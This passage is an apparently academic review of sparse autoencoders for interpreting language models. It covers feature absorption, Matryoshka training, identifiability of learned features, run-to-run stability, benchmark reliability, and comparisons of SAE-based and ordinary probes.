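Grammatical categories also have known definitions, but a model may not use the same categories. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked for singular and plural latents in Pythia-70M, using subject-verb agreement as the test. Removing the plural latents from the subject noun made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular noun made it produce plural verbs. The corresponding singular latents were less effective. Results for Gemma-2-2B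 and Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of a mark. If so, the autoencoder is not at fault when a search for a "singular" latent finds only a poor one. They also found latents that fire on plural nouns but have no effect on the verb, so a latent can match the definition of "plural" without contributing to agreement.

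*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to linguistic contrasts in English and Chinese. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain what such tests need to control for. A latent for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking it when the words change, whereas a latent for a particular word need not. To show that two languages share a feature, researchers should show that the latents distinguish the same contrast in both languages and that changing them has the same effect, not just that their directions are similar.

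### Errors in the description

In the comparisons described so far, researchers started with a property and looked for a latent to match it. When they start with a latent instead, its description is a second source of error. The description may be wrong even if the latent detects something perfectly.

Absorption is hard to discover from a latent's top examples. Strong firings of latent 6510 all suggest "starts with S", but "short" can't appear among them because the latent doesn't fire on that word. Top examples can therefore support a claim about precision but provide no evidence about recall. They can also leave out a latent's effect on the rest of the model. "Variants of the word *short*" describes well when latent 1085 fires, but not that the latent also passes on the information that the word starts with S.

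Convincing descriptions are also easy to produce. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an older language model from Google. People judged whether the sentences with the highest values along a given direction had something in common. They found a pattern for 80% of the model's own axes and for 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. So the patterns were at least partly real, because nearby sentences in the activation space resemble one another, but this is true in almost any direction. One axis had three confident and incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of texts.

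A good automated score for a latent's description is weak evidence that training found a meaningful direction. In an experiment where an autoencoder's directions barely moved from their random starting values, descriptions of its latents scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label based only on selected examples as weak evidence, and correct predictions on new positive and negative examples as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires tests on near misses (hard negatives). For "starts with S", these could include "cent", which starts with the same sound, and "island", whose second letter is S. Random negatives such as "dog" would not show whether the feature responds to an S at the start of a word, an S sound at the start, or an S anywhere in the word.

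A description should also distinguish its latent from others. "Starts with L" fits the top examples of both latent 7112 and latent 7657, but it would wrongly predict that each fires on the other's tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues call this descriptive collision. When someone searches a catalogue by label, the first match may be the wrong latent, or only one of several with the same description.

### Designs that reduce absorption

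Matryoshka training, which uses nested groups of latents, is the best-tested remedy for absorption. If the first group contains only the "starts with S" latent, that group's reconstruction of (1, 1) has a squared error of 1 when the latent fires on "short" and 2 when it doesn't.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) first illustrates the problem in a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general one that still fired on "Lily".

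They then compared dictionaries of 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The results below are for an average of 40 active latents per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

This is a large improvement with a modest drawback, and it persists as dictionaries grow. Shi and colleagues report a benchmark in which enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka.

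However, the first group acts as a small dictionary, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder direction, whereas absorption subtracts it, so they tried to make the two effects cancel by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, giving the first group a weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly.

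On Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested groups and gave each 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This reduced splitting and improved classification using a few latents, compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka training, and absorption stayed low. But a single set of weights cannot balance the two errors for every feature, because the right balance depends on how often the features occur together.

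*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds in a hierarchy differently. It replaces the usual encoder with matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It is unclear whether this makes the recovered features match known properties more exactly. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features, many of them related. Matching-pursuit encoders reconstructed its activations well but recovered the features poorly, because they reduced the error by using overlaps between feature directions.

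A low absorption rate also does not show that the model organises its features in the same hierarchy, since Matryoshka training imposes a hierarchy on any data. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method does not guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

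## Why does training not single out one correct set of features?

In the tests on spelling and chess, researchers knew which features to look for. For most of what a language model represents, they have only the activations, which may not be enough to determine the features. A model of some data is identifiable if the data could have come from only one choice of its hidden parts, here the feature directions. If two sets of directions fit the activations equally well, more training on the same kind of data cannot show which is right.

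Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write the problem as

X = HV

In the equation X = HV, each row of X is one token's activation, each row of V is one feature's direction, and H holds the feature values. Researchers know only X. Some ambiguity is harmless, such as reordering the features or doubling a direction and halving its values. But for any invertible matrix R, the product (HR)(R⁻¹V) also equals X, and the new directions can be arbitrary mixtures of the old ones. Sparsity might rule out these mixtures, because multiplying by R usually turns a row of H with a few non-zero values into a row with many.

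### When is a sparse solution unique?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that sparsity is enough to single out one correct set of features under three conditions. Let the true dictionary have M features, at most K of which are active at once.

1. Every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most K feature directions, with no negative weights.
2. No weighted sum of 2K or fewer directions comes close to cancelling out.
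3. Every set of K features occurs together somewhere, in sufficiently varied strengths.

The theorem applies to any other dictionary that also reproduces every activation exactly and meets the second condition for its own number of active features. Such a dictionary needs at least K active features. If it has fewer than M features in total, it must use at least 2K of them for some activations. If it matches the true dictionary in both numbers, it is the true dictionary. However, the theorem does not exclude a dictionary with more than M features and K or more active, and nobody knows M for a language model.

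Real activations probably break the first condition, since autoencoders leave errors that larger dictionaries may never remove. The third condition is very hard to meet, because even with only 1,000 features and K = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, far more than any text could contain. Some sets are also impossible, such as one with anger but without negative emotion. The conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so breaking them does not prove that the features are ambiguous. Peng and colleagues also prove weaker results for approximate dictionaries and for features in a hierarchy. But no method can separate two features that always occur together, because their separate directions never affect the data.

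### One activation, two explanations

The second condition fails for the earlier triangle of directions w₁, w₂ and w₃. They add up to zero, so they violate it as soon as two features can be active together. With w₁ for negative emotion and w₂ for French, a sad French text has the activation

w₁ + w₂ = (1/2, √3/2)

which itself has length 1. An autoencoder can code it with two latents, each with the value 1, at an L1 penalty of 2. Or it can have a single latent for "sad and in French" that points along w₁ + w₂, at a penalty of 1. Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, and the second has half the penalty. A latent of this kind, whose direction represents a combination of features, is a composite latent.

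For two unit directions with overlap c, the composite has a sparsity penalty of √(2 + 2c) instead of 2. The penalty is 1.41 for perpendicular directions and 1 for the triangle, where directions are 120° apart, so the reduction is largest when the directions point away from each other. In the toy networks, the features with such directions were mainly ones that rarely occur together, so the combinations with the largest reductions may also be the rarest.

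Peng and colleagues give a reason to expect separate features anyway. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", so they would do no better than with "tree" and "sidewalk". The argument works when the vocabulary is small, but a dictionary with spare latents can have "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree" at once.

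Some evidence suggests that real dictionaries contain composites. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. With 2,304 latents, about four of them active per direction, it explained 55% of the directions' variance. Leask and colleagues interpret the original latents as combinations of simpler concepts, but the experiment did not test whether the simpler parts occur in the model's activations or affect its output.

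### How the encoder adds to the problem

So far, each code had the right values, but a ReLU encoder that reads along w₁, w₂ and w₃ halves both values of the pair, as the readout did in the earlier example. The table compares the possible codes for w₁ + w₂.

| Code | Values | Squared error | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents, correct values | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Two latents, as the encoder reads them | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
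| One composite latent | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A differently trained encoder could get the pair right by using different encoder directions if no other pair occurs. No encoder of this form can do so if all three pairs occur. To return 1 for feature 1 on w₁, w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + w₃, its linear part must give 0 for w₂ and for w₃. Since w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, the linear part also gives 0 for w₁. The offset must therefore supply the 1, so the latent also fires when the input is w₂ alone.

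Adding a composite latent for each pair of features removes this difficulty. The three single features and the three pairs give six activations at the corners of a regular hexagon. If each corner u has its own latent, the encoder ReLU(2u·h − 1) gives 1 at that corner and 0 at the other five. This dictionary of six latents, three of them composite, therefore has no error and the lowest possible penalty, while the true dictionary of three cannot have an accurate encoder.

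A smaller dictionary does not remove the ambiguity. The directions −w₁, −w₂ and −w₃ also reproduce all six activations, because w₁ = (−w₂) + (−w₃). This reversed triangle swaps the activations that have one active feature with those that have two. If the two kinds are equally common, both triangles have the same average penalty, and the activations can't be used to tell which triangle is the true one.

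The plane is an extreme case, and overlaps in a space of thousands of dimensions can be much smaller. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) studied the effect of overlap size in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They treat the encoder as a one-pass approximation to a slow search for the best L1 code. A classical guarantee for that search holds only if inactive directions do not correlate too strongly with active ones, which they argue is impossible in a dictionary much larger than the space. When overlaps are large, a small change in the activation can abruptly change the best code, and a single-layer encoder cannot easily follow such jumps.

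They tested this on artificial data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active at a time. When the directions were independent, all the methods worked reasonably well. When the expected overlap between any two directions was 0.9, more than 95% of the latents in TopK dictionaries died at typical sparsity levels. Their own method, which adds a squared penalty and adjusts the L1 penalty for each latent, reduced this to about 41%. This shows that strong overlap can ruin training, but it doesn't show that features in language models overlap that strongly.

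A better encoder would solve only part of the problem. In the triangle example, an encoder that always found the code with the lowest loss would still use the composite latent whenever the dictionary contained one.

### Tests with known features

Artificial data with known correct directions can show how often training finds them. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% as k rose from 20 to 50. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a feature counted as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature's.

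Chen and colleagues also proposed a method that adjusts each latent's offset to control how often the latent fires. They prove that a simplified version recovers all features if the data follow their statistical model and meet further conditions. In their experiment, the practical version recovered all 128 features when its target frequencies covered the right range, but only five when they did not. The method therefore replaces the choice of k with an assumption about frequencies, although they describe it as free of tuning. The experiment shows how sensitive recovery can be to such choices, but not which setting would be right for a language model.

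Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) made the problem harder by using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct target sparsity.

| Design | Features recovered, all equally frequent | Features recovered, frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
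| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three designs in the second row still explained about 67% of the variance in the first test, and all four explained about 71% in the second. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when its directions are almost entirely wrong.

In the first test, TopK found the directions and the other three designs did not, although all four had the same kind of data. The data therefore did determine the directions, and the other three designs failed because of training, not identifiability. In the second test, the recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent ones, as with the London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet.

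The test may be harsher than real conditions because its data lay close to the limit at which features can be recovered. By the formula k log(n/k), even a decoder that knows the directions needs about 100 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, to recover 20 active features out of 3,200. However, the test was easier than real conditions in that its features were independent.

### Different runs, different latents

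If the activations determined the features and training found them, two runs with different random starting values would produce the same latents. Researchers usually count a latent as shared if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent in the other run. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so such a match rarely happens by chance.

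The share of latents that two training runs have in common varies widely between studies. According to Delisle and Tan, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two runs on Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Delisle and Tan's own tests of five models gave between 47% and 63%. Shi and colleagues report 94% for two dictionaries of 3,072 latents by Leask and colleagues. Part of the variation comes from the training method, since ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty share more latents across runs than TopK ones at similar sparsity. Some published stability is also an artefact of how the runs were set up. Shi and colleagues cite Brzozowski and Chung (2026) on a design that seemed stable because all runs had started from the same point.

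Delisle and Tan found that, in many models, the most important latents were less likely to recur across training runs than random ones. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

Massive activations explain why training does not single out one correct set of features. They stretch the data along one dominant direction, say (1, 0). An autoencoder can rebuild the activation (1, 0) with one latent along that direction, or with two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with the value 5/6, because their second components cancel. Many other pairs work equally well, and training a TopK autoencoder with room for two latents does not favor any of them, so each run ends up with a different set. Setting one of the two latents to zero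 then leaves (0.5, ±0.67), and the uncancelled 0.67 is a new error that makes the latent look important.

An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favor of the single latent, because the penalty is 1 for the single latent and 1.67 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Removing the dominant direction before training, and adding it back to the output, raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Even then, only 44–68% of latents across whole dictionaries had a match, so massive activations are not the only cause of instability.

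Many of the remaining differences may be harmless. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents have weak individual effects and respond mostly to rare surface forms. They also lie in subspaces that recur across runs, even though their individual directions differ.

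Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Their theory predicts that, with suitable sparsity, a small dictionary contains the most common features and a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents. In three hierarchies, including geography and species, the dictionaries recovered both general and specific categories best at one of the two largest sizes. Some general categories disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones.

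This is good evidence that training does not produce arbitrary latents, but it concerns vectors for whole texts, and the results for single tokens could differ. Recurrence also doesn't prove that a latent is correct. In the hexagon, every successful run would produce the same six latents, three of which would be composites.

### Random models and random directions

Another way to test whether autoencoders find something the model learned is to train them on models with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description and then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the right ones. The scores were similar for trained and random models, and both differed clearly from those for a control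 in which every token entered the model as fresh random noise.

An untrained model can have interpretable latents, possibly because its inputs already have sparse structure. If the input vectors are sparse combinations of directions, x = Dz, then a random matrix W turns them into Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the sparse values z. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure in the text this way, or even strengthen it, and leave open which effect matters more.

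In trained models, however, latents in later layers fired on an increasingly varied set of tokens. In random models, latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens, with no increase in variety in later layers. The experiment therefore shows that a good description score does not prove that a latent reflects learning, though the latents of trained models may still reflect some.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version produced the description scores mentioned earlier, which were only 0.03 below those of full training, and it explained nearly as much variance (0.79 against 0.85).

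But a latent's direction can change a lot in training and still have a similarity of 0.8 to its random start. It can consist of 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training, so its similarity to a real feature can reach 0.6, whereas a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. Training could also change the encoder freely.

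The versions with fully random parts are a stricter comparison, and they did worse on some tests:

- **Variance explained:** 0.58 with random latent directions and 0.60 with a random encoder, against 0.85 for full training.
- **Detecting a concept with one latent:** 0.70 and 0.65, against 0.70.
- **Changing one fact without changing others:** at most 0.62 and about 0.63, against about 0.72. An example is to move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.

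The detection test is the weakest evidence of learning because, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often correlate with a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders. Shi and colleagues add that researchers can distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones with tests that use a few latents to control a specific task.

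### Can benchmarks tell which dictionary is better?

Several of these tests come from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of SAEBench's evaluations. Its simplest check was running each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder, a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The last column of the table shows how far apart scores from two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

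| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classify texts with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Predict firings from descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Classify texts with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Change a targeted fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Disrupt one class by removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

If these thresholds also apply to Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the 0.03 gap in description scores is small but real. The gap of the same size in their one-latent classification test (0.69 against 0.72) could be noise.

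Chanin then checked whether the scores improve as an autoencoder trains. Scores often fell on two of the tests, the one in the last row of the table and one that measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier. When 500 latents were removed, autoencoders with more training scored lower on both.

The third check tested 35 trained autoencoders, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin added a perfect autoencoder built from the true directions and values, but it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on the bias-correction test. Classification scores rose with the quality of the recovered directions. With 16 latents, however, nearly all the autoencoders scored above 0.99, even though their directions were quite inaccurate, with average similarity to the true ones ranging from 0.56 to 0.79.

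Chanin could not check the description and fact-changing tests against known features because those tests need real language. The checks on training progress used only one language model, but they are enough to show that small differences between designs on these tests are often meaningless. Across four variants of Matryoshka training with three runs each, only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

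### Features that are not single directions

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that a feature is a direction with a strength, but some features may need more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues review work by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months in circles. A circle suits these concepts because they repeat, with Monday following Sunday, but it takes two dimensions, and a position on it is an angle rather than a strength.

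A sparse autoencoder has no latent for an angle, but it can cover the circle with several latents that each fire on one stretch. If the positions are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all these latents together changes neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty. Training can therefore identify the plane that contains the circle, but not a unique set of latents within it.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues also tested whether the circles affect the models' answers. They replaced the part of a model's activation that lies in the circle's plane with the same part from a different prompt. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activation. This suggests that the plane carries the relevant information, but not that the model calculates with angles. They did not run this test on GPT-2 small, which answered only 8 of 49 questions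 about days correctly. Shi and colleagues mention a rival explanation, in which twelve correlated one-dimensional features for the months form a similar circle when a network compresses them.

Bhalla and colleagues (2026) examined how dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B represent such shapes, using five designs, two dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. Reconstruction of a shape kept improving as they allowed more latents, even when the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the shape occupies. Each latent acted as a local detector, responding to only part of a shape, so a correct description of one latent gives little information about the whole. In the shape that represents years, for example, most dictionaries had some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits.

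To see a concept's shape, researchers have to find the latents that belong together. For colours, days and temperatures, statistics on which latents fire together identified these groups, but similarity of direction did not. Between training runs, directions within a concept's shape also matched better than directions across the whole dictionary. But this evidence comes mostly from sets of similar sentences at one layer, so it does not show how common such features are.

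### Maps at different scales

There may be no single correct set of features. Maps of the same country can differ in what they show and in how much detail, yet all be accurate. Similarly, a small dictionary could have one latent for negative emotion, while a larger one could have separate latents for anger, fear and grief. Someone searching for angry texts would choose the larger dictionary, and someone measuring overall mood might prefer the smaller one.

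The evidence partly supports comparing dictionaries of different sizes to maps with different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues took latents from a larger dictionary that had no close match in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one, which reduced its squared error by about 10%. Some latents persist across sizes, like towns that appear on every map. Some subspaces also recur, but different dictionaries split them into different latents, as maps can divide the same region differently.

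Unlike two accurate maps of the same country, the two triangles contradict each other, because one describes an activation as a single feature and the other describes it as two. They summarize the activations equally well, but they cannot both be right about what the model computed. Absorption is a different kind of defect, in which a feature fails to activate on a few obvious examples for no apparent reason.

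Choosing between contradictory dictionaries requires evidence beyond the activations they were trained on. For example, if later layers respond to sadness in the same way in French and English texts, that favours separate latents for sadness and French over a latent that combines them. Without such evidence, "this dictionary has a latent for sadness" is a safer claim than "the model has a feature for sadness".

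## Do sparse autoencoder features detect a known concept better than an ordinary probe?

A latent can be useful whether or not it matches one of the model's own features. Someone who wants to find sad texts only needs a detector that works, and the obvious alternative to a latent is an ordinary probe on the raw activations. Probes beat latents in the tests on first letters and chess positions, but most of those tests used only one or a few latents to represent the whole property. A fairer comparison trains a classifier on many latents and a probe on the raw activations, using the same labels for both.

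### From latents to a classifier

Suppose that people have labelled some texts as sad and others as not sad. SAE probing then takes five steps:

1. Run each text through the language model and store the activations at one layer.
2. Encode each activation h with an existing sparse autoencoder, which gives a list of latents z.
3. Pool the tokens, so that each text has a single list. The simplest way is to keep only the last token, because the model has mixed information from the earlier tokens into it. Another is to take each latent's largest value anywhere in the text.
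4. Select the k latents whose average values differ most between the sad and the other training texts.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each selected latent a weight, adds up the weighted values and turns the sum into a probability.

The ordinary probe skips steps 2 and 4 and fits the logistic regression directly to the activation. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

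Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that step 4 has a weakness because latents have different scales. Suppose latent A has the value 1 on 90% of sad texts and 10% of the others, latent B has the value 40 on 50% of sad texts and 45% of the others, and both are 0 on the remaining texts. The averages differ by 0.8 for A and by 2 for B, so the rule ranks B first, although B hardly separates the two groups. This matters less when k is large, because the rule then usually picks A as well.

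The argument for SAE probing is that the probe has fewer weights to fit. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers, so an ordinary probe fits 3,584 weights, while an SAE probe with k = 16 fits 16. If one of those 16 latents tracks sadness well, a handful of labels might be enough. But the latents are computed only from h and lose some of its information, which could make the SAE probe less accurate. A nonlinear step can still make the remaining information easier to read, as the ReLU did when two features shared one dimension.

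### 113 tasks and four difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this question in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks include judging whether a headline appeared on a front page, a name belongs to a basketball player, a tweet expresses sadness or a sentence is grammatical. The main experiments used activations from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the core results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B.

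They expected latents to help most when labels were scarce or unreliable, so they made the tasks harder in four ways. They also avoided the common error of trying many SAE probes and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data. They chose a method as a practitioner would, by picking the one with the highest AUC on separate validation data. They first chose from logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all on raw activations. They then added SAE probes to the set and measured how much the test AUC of the chosen method changed.

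This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. They don't resemble each other when labels are wrong or the data are shifted, so in those two conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training texts | Slightly lower AUC |
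| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training texts | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% positive texts | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Lower AUC on average |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with changed test texts, such as translations | Often lower AUC |

With ample data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and for up to 40 in harder conditions. These probes did best on the validation data, but choosing them did not improve results on new texts. Including more methods increases the chance of picking one that did well by luck, which could put SAE probes at a disadvantage. However, the best SAE probe also did worse on average in direct comparisons.

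Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the ordinary probes did best there, which could have favored those probes. They also chose the dictionaries and the values of k partly from test results, which could have favored the SAE probes. Dictionary size hardly mattered, but the best SAE probes used dictionaries with many active latents per token and a large k, which leaves more latents to interpret than a small k would.

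One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the test data shifted to French translations, because it does not fire on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet worked in several languages, but a latent found on English texts may represent English wording instead of a meaning, and English labels are not enough to tell which.

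The researchers also asked whether the SAE probes relied on irrelevant latents. For three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model rank the top eight latents by relevance from their descriptions, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the third needed all eight latents. The gains were small compared with the loss from the shift, so the relevant latents themselves must have generalised poorly.

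Across eight autoencoder designs published between 2023 and 2024, newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. The tasks have since become a standard test. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses them to compare neurons with learned dictionaries, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses them to compare dictionary-learning methods.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with different tasks in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts at a time from the labels of Gemma Scope latents and had GPT-4o mini write texts that contained each concept. The test set also included near misses, which used a related word in another sense. One of the best and simplest detectors subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it, then measures how far a new activation points along the difference. Sparse autoencoders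 were not competitive, even though every concept came from the label of an existing latent, so wrong labels may be part of the problem.

### How pooling created an apparent advantage

In an earlier study at Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues (2024) found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset of synthetic texts about biological weapons. They took the largest value of each latent over all tokens, and did the same for each dimension of the raw activations.

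Applying the same pooling to both methods puts the ordinary probe at a disadvantage, because individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Suppose a token with the concept has the activation (3, 3). A text with the two tokens (3, 0) and (0, 3) lacks the concept, yet its pooled activation is also (3, 3). A latent aligned with the diagonal avoids this confusion, because the encoder evaluates each token before pooling.

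Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a better baseline, which learns two directions, q and v:

score = Σₜ wₜ (hₜ · v)

The weights wₜ are proportional to exp(hₜ · q) and add up to 1. The direction q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe measures at each token. The probe can therefore find a concept anywhere in the text without treating single positions as meaningful.

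| SAE probes | Ordinary probes | Datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Largest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either of these, chosen on validation data | Last token or the weighted sum, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

SAE probes won nine times as often when only they used the whole text. When the ordinary probes used it too, more than half of these wins disappeared, leaving a win rate of 8.7%. This comparison used a random sample of 60 datasets, so each win rate represents a dozen wins or fewer, and some of the remaining wins could be due to chance.

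### A study in favour of latents

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that latents beat raw activations. Their tasks were recognising harmful prompts, recognising attempts to get round a model's safety training, and detecting toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens, recorded 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the whole list without selecting latents.

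On toxic text, this method had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data. An ordinary probe scored 0.80 to 0.85, and a probe on a few selected latents scored 0.75 to 0.80. The method also usually beat a classifier that used only weighted word counts.

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | 113, on many subjects | A few, mostly about safety |
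| **Latents used** | 16 or 128 in the main tests | All, as yes-or-no values |
| **Tokens the SAE probe sees** | The last, or all | All |
| **Tokens the ordinary probe sees** | The last, or all | The last |
| **Better method** | Ordinary probe | SAE probe |

The second study's weak point is that its ordinary probe read only the last token, while its SAE probe read the whole text. The same mismatch inflated the SAE probes' wins in the other study. The sums also grow with the length of a text, so differences in length may have helped the classifier.

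Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because the two studies also differ in data, selection of latents and classifier. Using every latent may help detect toxicity, which takes many forms. Turning the latents into yes-or-no values probably matters less, since Kantamneni and colleagues tried it and found no significant benefit. Running the weighted-sum baseline on the toxicity data would be decisive.

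The results on toxicity are also mixed. Gallifant and colleagues compared methods across layers and language pairs. The full set of latents reached the highest scores, but a small selected set scored higher on average and varied less. Classifiers trained on English and tested on other languages lost 15 to 20% of their F1 score.

### New combinations of familiar features

Both kinds of probe can fail when known features occur in combinations absent from the training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to superposition and to how autoencoders learn their directions.

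Suppose the directions for negative emotion (w₁), French (w₂) and "mentions a dog" (w₃) form an equilateral triangle, and every training text is in French and is either sad or about a dog, but never both. The sad texts have the activation w₁ + w₂ and the others have w₂ + w₃, so a probe for sadness can succeed in training by detecting the absence of a dog. A sad English text about a dog has the activation w₁ + w₃, which is equally far from the two training points. A boundary halfway between them passes through this point, so the probe cannot classify the text.

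More varied training data would fix this example, but with superposition there may be no correct linear boundary to find. Let a text count as sad if its negative emotion is stronger than 0.5, and consider four texts:

| Negative emotion | French | Dog | Reading along w₁ | Sad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | No |

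The last text's activation lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no straight line can separate it from them. A decoder given the three directions can still recover the right values, because at most two features are active at once.

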